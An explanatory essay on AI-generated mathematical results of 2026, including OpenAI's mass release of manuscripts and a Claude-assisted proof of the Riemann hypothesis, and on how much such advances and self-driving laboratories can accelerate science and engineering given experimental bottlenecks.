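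On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to solve them even if they were open. The model solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%, including 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics by one ranking. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took as long, the total was about 32 hours per success, which is still very little time for problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

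A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

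People did much less here than in the earlier cases. They set up the procedure and edited the write-up of one major result. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not comment on this.

The manuscripts went well beyond pure mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Isaac Kim, who works on quantum computing, found a "shocking" list of problems from that field and related physics among them. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

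### Six weeks with Claude

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood set, all the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are distributed as evenly as possible. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of similar functions.

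The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland tested it with two independent checkers, which took 28 minutes and just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

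Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, which might differ from the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that two independent tools checked for this by comparing Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and found that they matched.

Alpöge describes the work in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. His timeline starts on 6 October, with one of the results that OpenAI published that day, and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified version of the problem, so he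 steered the search towards a setting where they might work again. This led to a long chain of transformations that could replace Stepanov's technique.

Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be, and much else. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he warns that his summary of those parts might make no sense.

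It is unclear how much Alpöge's steering mattered. He had wanted to solve this problem since his youth and had spent years learning the tools for it. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis without him in August, it failed, although the attempt produced a lesser result about the zeta function. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, which may have been stronger than the one that failed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he has not published his prompts or the amount of compute he used. Without that information, nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of his steering from that of a stronger model.

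Hardly anybody expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus put the likely date at 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 35 days before the announcement.

### Are the ideas new?

AI can clearly prove very hard theorems, but a sceptic might say that it only combines known methods with superhuman patience. Ruthenis argued this about the results up to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluids that OpenAI's model solved in September. Ruthenis called these results "conceptually stale" because they were mostly counterexamples and other laborious constructions that taught mathematicians little.

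The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes this harder to maintain, though it does not settle the question. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version combined many things that people had already tried. His first impression is that the full proof's ingredients are completely different. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the full proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. Either way, it would impress most mathematicians, many of whom had assumed that only a new theory could prove the hypothesis.

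### What remains open

P versus NP, probably the most important open problem in computer science, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture also remain open, although OpenAI's October manuscripts include partial results on both. Within days of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but also thinks 5% was too low.

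In late October OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Proving existence is part of another prize problem, but the form OpenAI announced is a weak one. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that this form does not count under the official problem description unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the "mass gap". OpenAI has not proved those.

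OpenAI's model also failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried before the October release. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish those problems too. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell which kinds of mathematics are still too hard for AI.

### Is the whole field moving faster?

Mathematics has never progressed faster, if progress means the number of open problems solved. But solving problems is only part of the work, and nobody has measured the pace of the whole field the way METR tried to for AI research at Anthropic.

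Individual mathematicians report large time savings. Geordie Williamson told Quanta that he can now run an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken two weeks, though most of these experiments fail. Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method in about a week, after several failed attempts of his own. These are early adopters describing their best cases, so the average gain is probably smaller.

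Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, build theories and explain them to others. In July Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, because the questions they asked were boring, obviously true or obviously false. If finding proofs made up half of the work, instant proofs would only double the field's pace. In an October lecture, Tao argued that solving problems is a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it alone now harms mathematics.

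Alpöge's timeline may be the best evidence that mathematics is speeding up. In it, a result from 6 October was the starting point for a much greater one six weeks later. Mathematicians would normally need far longer to digest a discovery of that size and build on it. But Keating's first impression suggests that the later proof may owe little to OpenAI's main result on the zeta function, and few mathematicians have access to an internal Anthropic model.

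### Proofs that nobody has understood

AI is producing results much faster than people are absorbing them. OpenAI's guide to its October manuscripts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a proof in Lean. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them.

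A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean proof is sound, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers who studied the paper to understand the certified proof may therefore have studied a different argument.

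The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Buzzard, who helped to verify it, says that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge held back Claude's written version, calling it unreadable. Press reports said it was 250,000 pages long, but that figure may be unreliable, because Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it. By December nobody had published a full, readable account of the proof.

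The backlog may shrink, partly because AI can also help explain proofs. One team has cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). OpenAI kept its 1,147-page explanation of the Yang–Mills proof secret, but within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

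Some uses of a theorem do not require understanding its proof. Number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They can now drop that assumption for the family of functions that Alpöge covered, without reading his proof. An AI system can likewise build on any theorem that Lean has accepted. So the backlog limits what people learn from the new mathematics more than it limits what AI can prove next.

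## Does faster mathematics speed up science and engineering?

New mathematics could help the other sciences in two ways. Scientists and engineers might use a theorem directly, or mathematicians might find an algorithm that reduces the computation needed for simulation, optimisation or design. An AI trained on mathematics might also turn out to be good at other work, and science would then speed up because of the AI's broader skills rather than its theorems.

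People use new mathematical results directly less often than one might expect, because they seldom wait for a proof before acting on an idea. Kepler guessed in 1611 that the tightest way to pack equal balls is the pyramid that grocers use for oranges. Grocers used it without waiting for the proof, which came only in 1998, according to Empirical Health's *Sphere packing, AI, and mathematical beauty*.

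Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives a more recent example. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Researchers took another 14 months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter trip exists. Such a proof lets people stop searching, but a delivery company could have used the route from the first day. The Riemann hypothesis is similar, since Understanding AI notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true.

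### What engineers do with fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. At each point, pressure, internal friction (viscosity) and any outside force determine how the velocity changes. Engineers can rarely solve the equations exactly, so a computer estimates how the velocities change over a very short time, moves the fluid forward slightly, and repeats (Understanding AI, *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*). These simulations help people design wings, forecast the weather and study blood flow.

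For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth flow could rise without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Уравнения, по которым считают* (2026), the precise result is that, for any positive viscosity, some smooth outside force will drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at an estimated cost of several million dollars.

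For *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked specialists what this changes. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that works on turbulence, answered "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University pointed out that the equations are only an approximation, and that engineers care whether it is accurate enough for the conditions they work in. A real fluid consists of molecules and compresses at high speed, so it would stop obeying these equations long before its speed became infinite. The force in the proof is also so contrived that it probably has no direct relevance to any physical system.

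Terence Tao had made much the same point five days before the announcement. He wrote that fluid simulation is a mature subject whose limits are well understood, and that a blow-up result would not radically change how people model weather or climate.

The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* was more hopeful, suggesting that better theoretical guarantees can lead to more reliable predictions and designs. That would have been reasonable if OpenAI had proved that flows always stay smooth, but it proved that they sometimes don't. Its proof also relies on the specially chosen force, so it qualifies for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole, according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, but Schaefer's point applies to it too, because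 any blow-up takes place where the equations no longer describe a real fluid.

Better mathematics might solve an expensive problem in fluid engineering. Beroz says that a new aircraft can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of that time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind tunnels because the software is so bad. On those figures, a cheap and accurate way to simulate turbulence could save up to five years and $15 billion per aircraft. The blow-up proof contains no such method. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech thinks the techniques behind it could in principle give engineers new insights, but nobody has yet shown how.

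### A better algorithm on paper

Linear programming looks more promising, because the new mathematics includes an algorithm. A factory might use linear programming to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials and machine time. The limits define a flat-sided shape called a polyhedron, with one dimension for each product. If a best plan exists, at least one corner of the shape gives it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it can't improve the plan.

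The simplex method is still among the most widely used tools for logistics and supply chains, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). In 1972 mathematicians proved that its running time can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, but this hardly matters in practice. Sophie Huiberts, a specialist at the French research agency CNRS, told the magazine that "nobody's seen it not be fast".

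On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls trying to settle through a joint online project in 2010. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polyhedron are connected by a path of edges whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of dimensions and faces. OpenAI found polyhedra that need much longer paths. A simplex method that keeps strictly to the edges must therefore be very slow on some problems, however it chooses its route.

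In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. According to an AI that Huiberts consulted, the smallest of these polyhedra has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take ten billion billion digits. More importantly, real simplex programs don't keep strictly to the edges; for example, they can shift the limits slightly. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, had already shown that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. The group, including Huiberts, modelled the algorithm as well as its input data so that the theory would match what users already see. Much of the theory of simplex explains why an old tool works so well.

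OpenAI's other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Earlier algorithms with a polynomial guarantee may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a guaranteed maximum number of steps that depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has.

This is a great theoretical advance, but most users would not notice the difference, because ordinary software stores every number to the same precision, about 16 digits. Competing methods are also good. Interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the polyhedron, usually take 20 to 200 rounds whatever the size of the problem, according to NVIDIA, which makes a linear programming solver.

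"Polynomial" also covers a very wide range of speeds. For a problem with 1,000 limits and a similar number of quantities, one interior-point round might take about a billion steps, so a computer doing a million billion steps a second would finish 200 rounds in under a thousandth of a second. An algorithm whose steps grew with the tenth power of the problem's size would be polynomial too, but the same computer would need about 30 million years. (The tenth power is only an illustration, not the figure for OpenAI's algorithm.)

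The ellipsoid method was the first linear programming algorithm with a polynomial-time guarantee, but it was too slow in practice to replace simplex. Interior-point methods also have such a guarantee, and they became standard tools. OpenAI's algorithm might lead to something equally useful, but the guarantee by itself is a weak reason to expect it to beat current software.

Two Microsoft researchers proved the KLS conjecture in October with the help of AI agents, but the proof has a similar limitation. The conjecture concerns the best way to cut a high-dimensional shape in two, which affects how quickly a random walk explores a probability distribution. Statisticians use such walks to draw samples. According to *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026), the best earlier bound got slowly worse as the number of dimensions rose, and the proof removes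 this dependence. This gives users a better guarantee of the walks' speed but doesn't make the walks faster.

AI could also improve such tools without any new theorem, by writing better code, but one attempt did not hold up. A programmer used AI to write popso, a solver for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and advertised it as solving more problems than two established programs. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts objects that the programmer had clearly tuned popso on the test problems, which invalidates the comparison. A developer of another solver pointed out that parts of popso's code came from the same two programs.

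### When the theorem is about the product

Software is the clearest case of direct use, because a theorem can be about the program that people run. According to Hindustan Times, Lean began as a tool for checking software and later spread to mathematics.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such verification as practical for many projects that could never have afforded years of expert work.

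Programmers often test libraries by "fuzzing", or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. Unlike fuzzing, a proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under certain conditions. Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, verified the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why ordinary tests had missed it.

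The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that seL4, the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a full proof, took about 20 person-years of human effort for 200,000 lines. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That figure greatly overstates the gain, since AI-written proofs can be very long-winded, and showing that a program won't crash is much easier than showing that it does everything it should. But even a small fraction of it would be a large saving in labor.

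The guarantees cover only the stated properties of single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a simulated Linux environment. Somebody also has to define correct behaviour. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that this is much messier for software than for mathematics, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

A separate experiment at Anthropic gives an idea of how much it matters to define what to check. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs. The model found eight of them when it reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

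Verified software makes computers safer, but it does little for chemistry. A simulation of a molecule can be free of bugs and still use the wrong physics. The larger effect may be on AI research, where the time people spend checking AI-written code can limit the pace. If proofs replaced some of that checking, they would speed up step 1 of the argument, not step 2.

### How long mathematics takes to become useful

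The strongest evidence that mathematics drives science comes from history. In a 1960 lecture, the physicist Eugene Wigner marvelled at how often concepts that mathematicians introduce for one problem turn out to matter elsewhere. One of his examples is the square root of −1. Italian mathematicians introduced it as a fictitious quantity to help solve cubic equations, and centuries later it became fundamental to quantum mechanics.

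Klainerman (2022), in *Reflections on an Essay by Wigner*, finds the usefulness of mathematics in physics less mysterious than Wigner did. Both fields grew out of numbers and shapes, so it may not be surprising that the mathematics most relevant to physics did too. Mathematicians have also found fruitful problems through physics. Klainerman admits this is not a full explanation, and calls the discovery of complex numbers (those that use the square root of −1) entirely accidental.

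If Klainerman is right, the choice of problems matters a great deal. An AI benefits from people's sense of what is worth asking when it works on problems they pose, but if it posed its own, it could produce any number of theorems that lead nowhere.

Most of AI's famous results from 2026 also differ from Wigner's examples because they prove or disprove statements that people had already written down. Complex numbers, one of Wigner's examples, were a new concept that physicists used in their theories. A proof can contain concepts that matter more than the statement it proves. The Riemann proof may contain some, but mathematicians would first have to find them among millions of lines of code.

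AI could shorten some of the delays between new mathematics and its use, but not others. Complex numbers came from work on cubic equations and were later used in quantum mechanics. Physicists developed that theory because experiments forced them to, and faster work on cubic equations would not have made those experiments happen sooner. In other cases, the delay occurs because the people who need the mathematics don't know it exists. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI is unusually good at connecting ideas from different fields because it can read across all of them. It quotes a theoretical physicist who asks GPT whether a concept exists in other disciplines and gets back the names that several fields use for it.

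Noahpinion also argues that many minor results add up, and that an obscure theorem will occasionally turn out to be important. Linear algebra became perhaps the most useful mathematics ever invented, though nobody knew at first what vectors were good for. Noahpinion's claim seems right over decades. But the argument for an explosion depends on practical benefits within a few years, and the historical examples give little reason to expect them that soon.

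### Does the skill carry over?

The AI itself could also speed up science and engineering if its methods work outside mathematics. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He counts making better AI among those things. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, described mathematics as an early warning of changes across science and society, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

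By contrast, Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Noahpinion expects a golden age of science but says AI may never become much better than people at judgement and intuition.

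These views are partly about different things, so both could be right. Yudkowsky's claim is about the training method, which developers could apply to each new field using tests from that field. The sceptical view is mainly about whether a model that has learned mathematics will be good at something else without being trained for it. If both are right, AI would become excellent at one testable task after another, but only after somebody had built a test for each.

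The bug experiments offer some evidence for Yudkowsky. When models reviewed code without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the gain may come from memory, because later models could recall most of the bugs that had become public by 2024. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five respectively. Software is a poor test of the dispute, however, since the sceptics already expect AI to do well at coding.

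Fields where checking an answer takes longer would provide a better test. Training on checked answers may take thousands of attempts, which is practical when a computer can check each one quickly. Testing a thousand battery designs one at a time, for three months each, would take 250 years. A laboratory with a thousand test stations could run all the tests at once, but it would still wait three months for the first results. Simulation could provide faster tests, but only if it is accurate enough that designs that work on the computer also work in reality. According to Beroz, aircraft engineers still can't rely on simulation to be that accurate.

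## How far can intelligence replace experiments?

Most of the physical sciences depend on real-world tests, as aircraft engineering does. This is the main objection to step 2 of the argument. However fast an AI thinks, it still has to wait for cells to divide, for patients to respond to a drug, or for somebody to build a particle collider.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the classic version of the objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium. He was answering a forecast that a superhuman AI would solve protein folding in a few hours, email rush orders to online laboratories, and two days later have the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine. He called the belief behind this forecast "thinkism", the idea that anyone clever enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. Kelly argued that no intelligence could discover how cells age by reading all the existing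 literature, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. He also argued that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Part of the forecast has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares to millions of years of laboratory work. But the nanomachine that was forecast to follow two days later did not arrive, and AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

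Kelly also accepted that AI would speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly. His argument works well against the prediction of an overnight singularity, but is much weaker against the prediction of a century of progress in ten years, because ten years leaves time for many experiments.

### The returns to being smarter

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, takes a position between Kelly and the forecasters Kelly attacked. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from training more pilots, and a field that is short of something other than intelligence gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could be in short supply or set a limit:

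- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and chemical reactions take a certain time, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny errors grow so quickly that a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can.
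- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, an AI might develop a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei still gives the limits too much weight, and doubts that anyone can be confident they are unavoidable. That seems fair, but researchers would have to test a new method against the old one before relying on it, which also takes time.

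Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new method such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

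These examples suggest that biology is short of insight, but they are all successes. A fair count would include the equally clever ideas that failed when tested.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of biological progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, although both are a hundredfold speed-up. His reason is that some experiments have to follow one another, so each line of research takes a minimum amount of time, while any number of lines can run side by side. With enough lines, a decade could produce an enormous amount, but the first year would still produce little.

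### A formula for the limit

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, that the slow steps limit how fast an algorithm can run, goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl in the 1960s. The same arithmetic applies to research. If p is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1−p) + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes three years of thinking and two years of experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes 11 days. The experiments still take two years, so the whole project runs only about 2.5 times as fast.

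| What changes | Thinking | Experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 24 months | 1 |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 0.4 months | 24 months | 2.5 |
| The same, and experiments run three times faster | 0.4 months | 8 months | 7 |
| The same, but instead the project needs only a tenth of the experiments | 0.4 months | 2.4 months | 22 |
| All three changes | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 52 |

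Making the thinking another ten times faster would save only ten more days. Once AI can do the thinking quickly, how long a project takes depends almost entirely on how many experiments it needs and how long they take.

Some waiting can't be shortened at all. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) model a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of biological waiting. If very advanced AI made the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and biological waiting would rise from 8% of the total to 83%. With the twofold gains they considered realistic for 2025 AI, the project would run 1.8 times as fast.

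They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. These took six years on average, and 73% of the time went on something other than carrying out experiments. If all of that time were spent thinking, thinking 100 times faster would make the projects about 3.6 times as fast. But the 73% includes getting the work published, and a cleverer researcher could not shorten the wait for peer review. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review, so journals could shorten the wait.

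Almost all of the eight thought the assumed gains were too high for designing and carrying out experiments. The sample is tiny. AI has also become much better at reasoning since then, which weakens their doubts about design more than their doubts about carrying out experiments, because cells still take as long to divide.

### Choosing better experiments

In the table, needing fewer experiments gives the largest gain of any single change to the experiments. Laboratories often reduce the number they need with a method called Bayesian optimisation. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next experiment where the model predicts a good result or where its prediction is very uncertain.

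Suppose a chemist wants a recipe among the best 1% of all possible recipes. Choosing at random, the chemist needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because the chance that all 69 miss is 0.99^69, or about 0.5. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median published algorithm for choosing experiments needs a sixth as many as the method it is compared with, which would reduce the 69 to about 12. The savings range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

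Most of these comparisons are with random choice, which an expert should easily beat. In a simple test where only the temperature could be changed, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. The algorithm had a larger advantage in a harder test with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but by the 15th the algorithm had overtaken them on average. It found the best recipe within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

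If the experiments have to run one after another, a sixfold saving in experiments would raise the speed-up in the worked example from 2.5 to about 14. A 1.3-fold saving would raise it only to 3.2.

The advantage also shrinks in a long search, because a laboratory that tries most of the possibilities will find the best one whatever order it tries them in. The advantage peaks at roughly 10 to 20 experiments per variable. Adesiji and colleagues found in simulations that the number of experiments needed rises steeply when good recipes are very rare and the measurements are noisy. More basically, somebody has to tell the algorithm which variables to change. Models that can reason about chemistry might do better than these benchmarks by suggesting variables that nobody has thought of.

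### When can a simulation replace the experiment?

A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them. Chemistry meets the first condition. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a molecule, so a computer could in principle predict most of chemistry without a laboratory.

The calculation is difficult because electrons affect one another. An exact solution must account for every way of arranging them among the orbitals (the states they can occupy) included in the calculation. If half the electrons spin each way, 10 electrons in 10 orbitals have about 64,000 possible arrangements, 20 electrons in 20 orbitals have about 34 billion, and 40 electrons in 40 orbitals have about 20 billion trillion. Chemists therefore rely on approximations, and the more accurate ones tend to need more computation.

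AI has made good approximations much faster to compute. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn from quantum calculations and then predict the energy of a new molecule in seconds. But the standard models fail badly on chemical reactions, in which bonds break and form, because they learned mostly from stable molecules. Researchers have trained a version on reactions that does much better, but they first had to know what the training data lacked.

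Quantum computers might one day supply nearly exact answers, but the impressive figures so far are estimates for future machines. *The convergent laboratory* was written partly by employees of companies developing these technologies, including NVIDIA and PsiQuantum, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat.

Nobody has the equations for ageing. Researchers would have to build a simulated body from measurements, then compare its predictions with real people as they grew older. Kelly argued in 2008 that testing a model takes as long as the process it represents. Particle physicists have excellent equations, but they want to find out where those equations fail. They can't learn this from a simulated collision, because it follows whatever theory the programmers put in.

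### Thousands of experiments at once

Laboratories can also run experiments in parallel. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design mixtures that make proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that the robots tested 29,527 mixtures in six months. Each mixture incubated for about 20 hours, so testing them one at a time would have taken about 67 years.

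The six months covered six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The biology required only five days of incubation across all six rounds, assuming the mixtures in each round incubated together. The remaining time presumably went on running hundreds of plates through the machines, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and fixing problems such as chemicals that would not stay dissolved.

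The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Not all of the reduction came from GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract, and the team gave GPT-5 the paper describing the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures.

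But running experiments in parallel does not shorten a single long test, such as a three-month battery test or a two-year drug trial.

### How much faster are self-driving laboratories?

Ginkgo's set-up is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the software uses what it has learned so far to select an experiment, turns it into instructions for the robots, analyses the results, and then repeats the cycle.

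The table shows four speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues and Huerta and colleagues report.

| Task | With automation | Usual method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering a protein | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 |
| Making 20 related compounds | 72 hours | 120 hours | 1.7 |
| Finding a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene | 5 weeks | 60 weeks (estimate) | 12 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | 8 days | about 340 days (estimate) | about 40 |

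The two largest figures depend on estimates of how long people would have taken. *Infrastructure First* (2026) puts the usual pace at only a few experiments per person per day, so the robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days did far more than one chemist could. It handled 16 samples at a time and worked day and night, and a team of chemists would narrow the gap. In the catalyst search, scientists edited the software's statistical model to add their own knowledge of chemistry, so automation was only part of the reason for the speed.

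The protein project shows how much time can be lost even when the machine is fast. It took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and that continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

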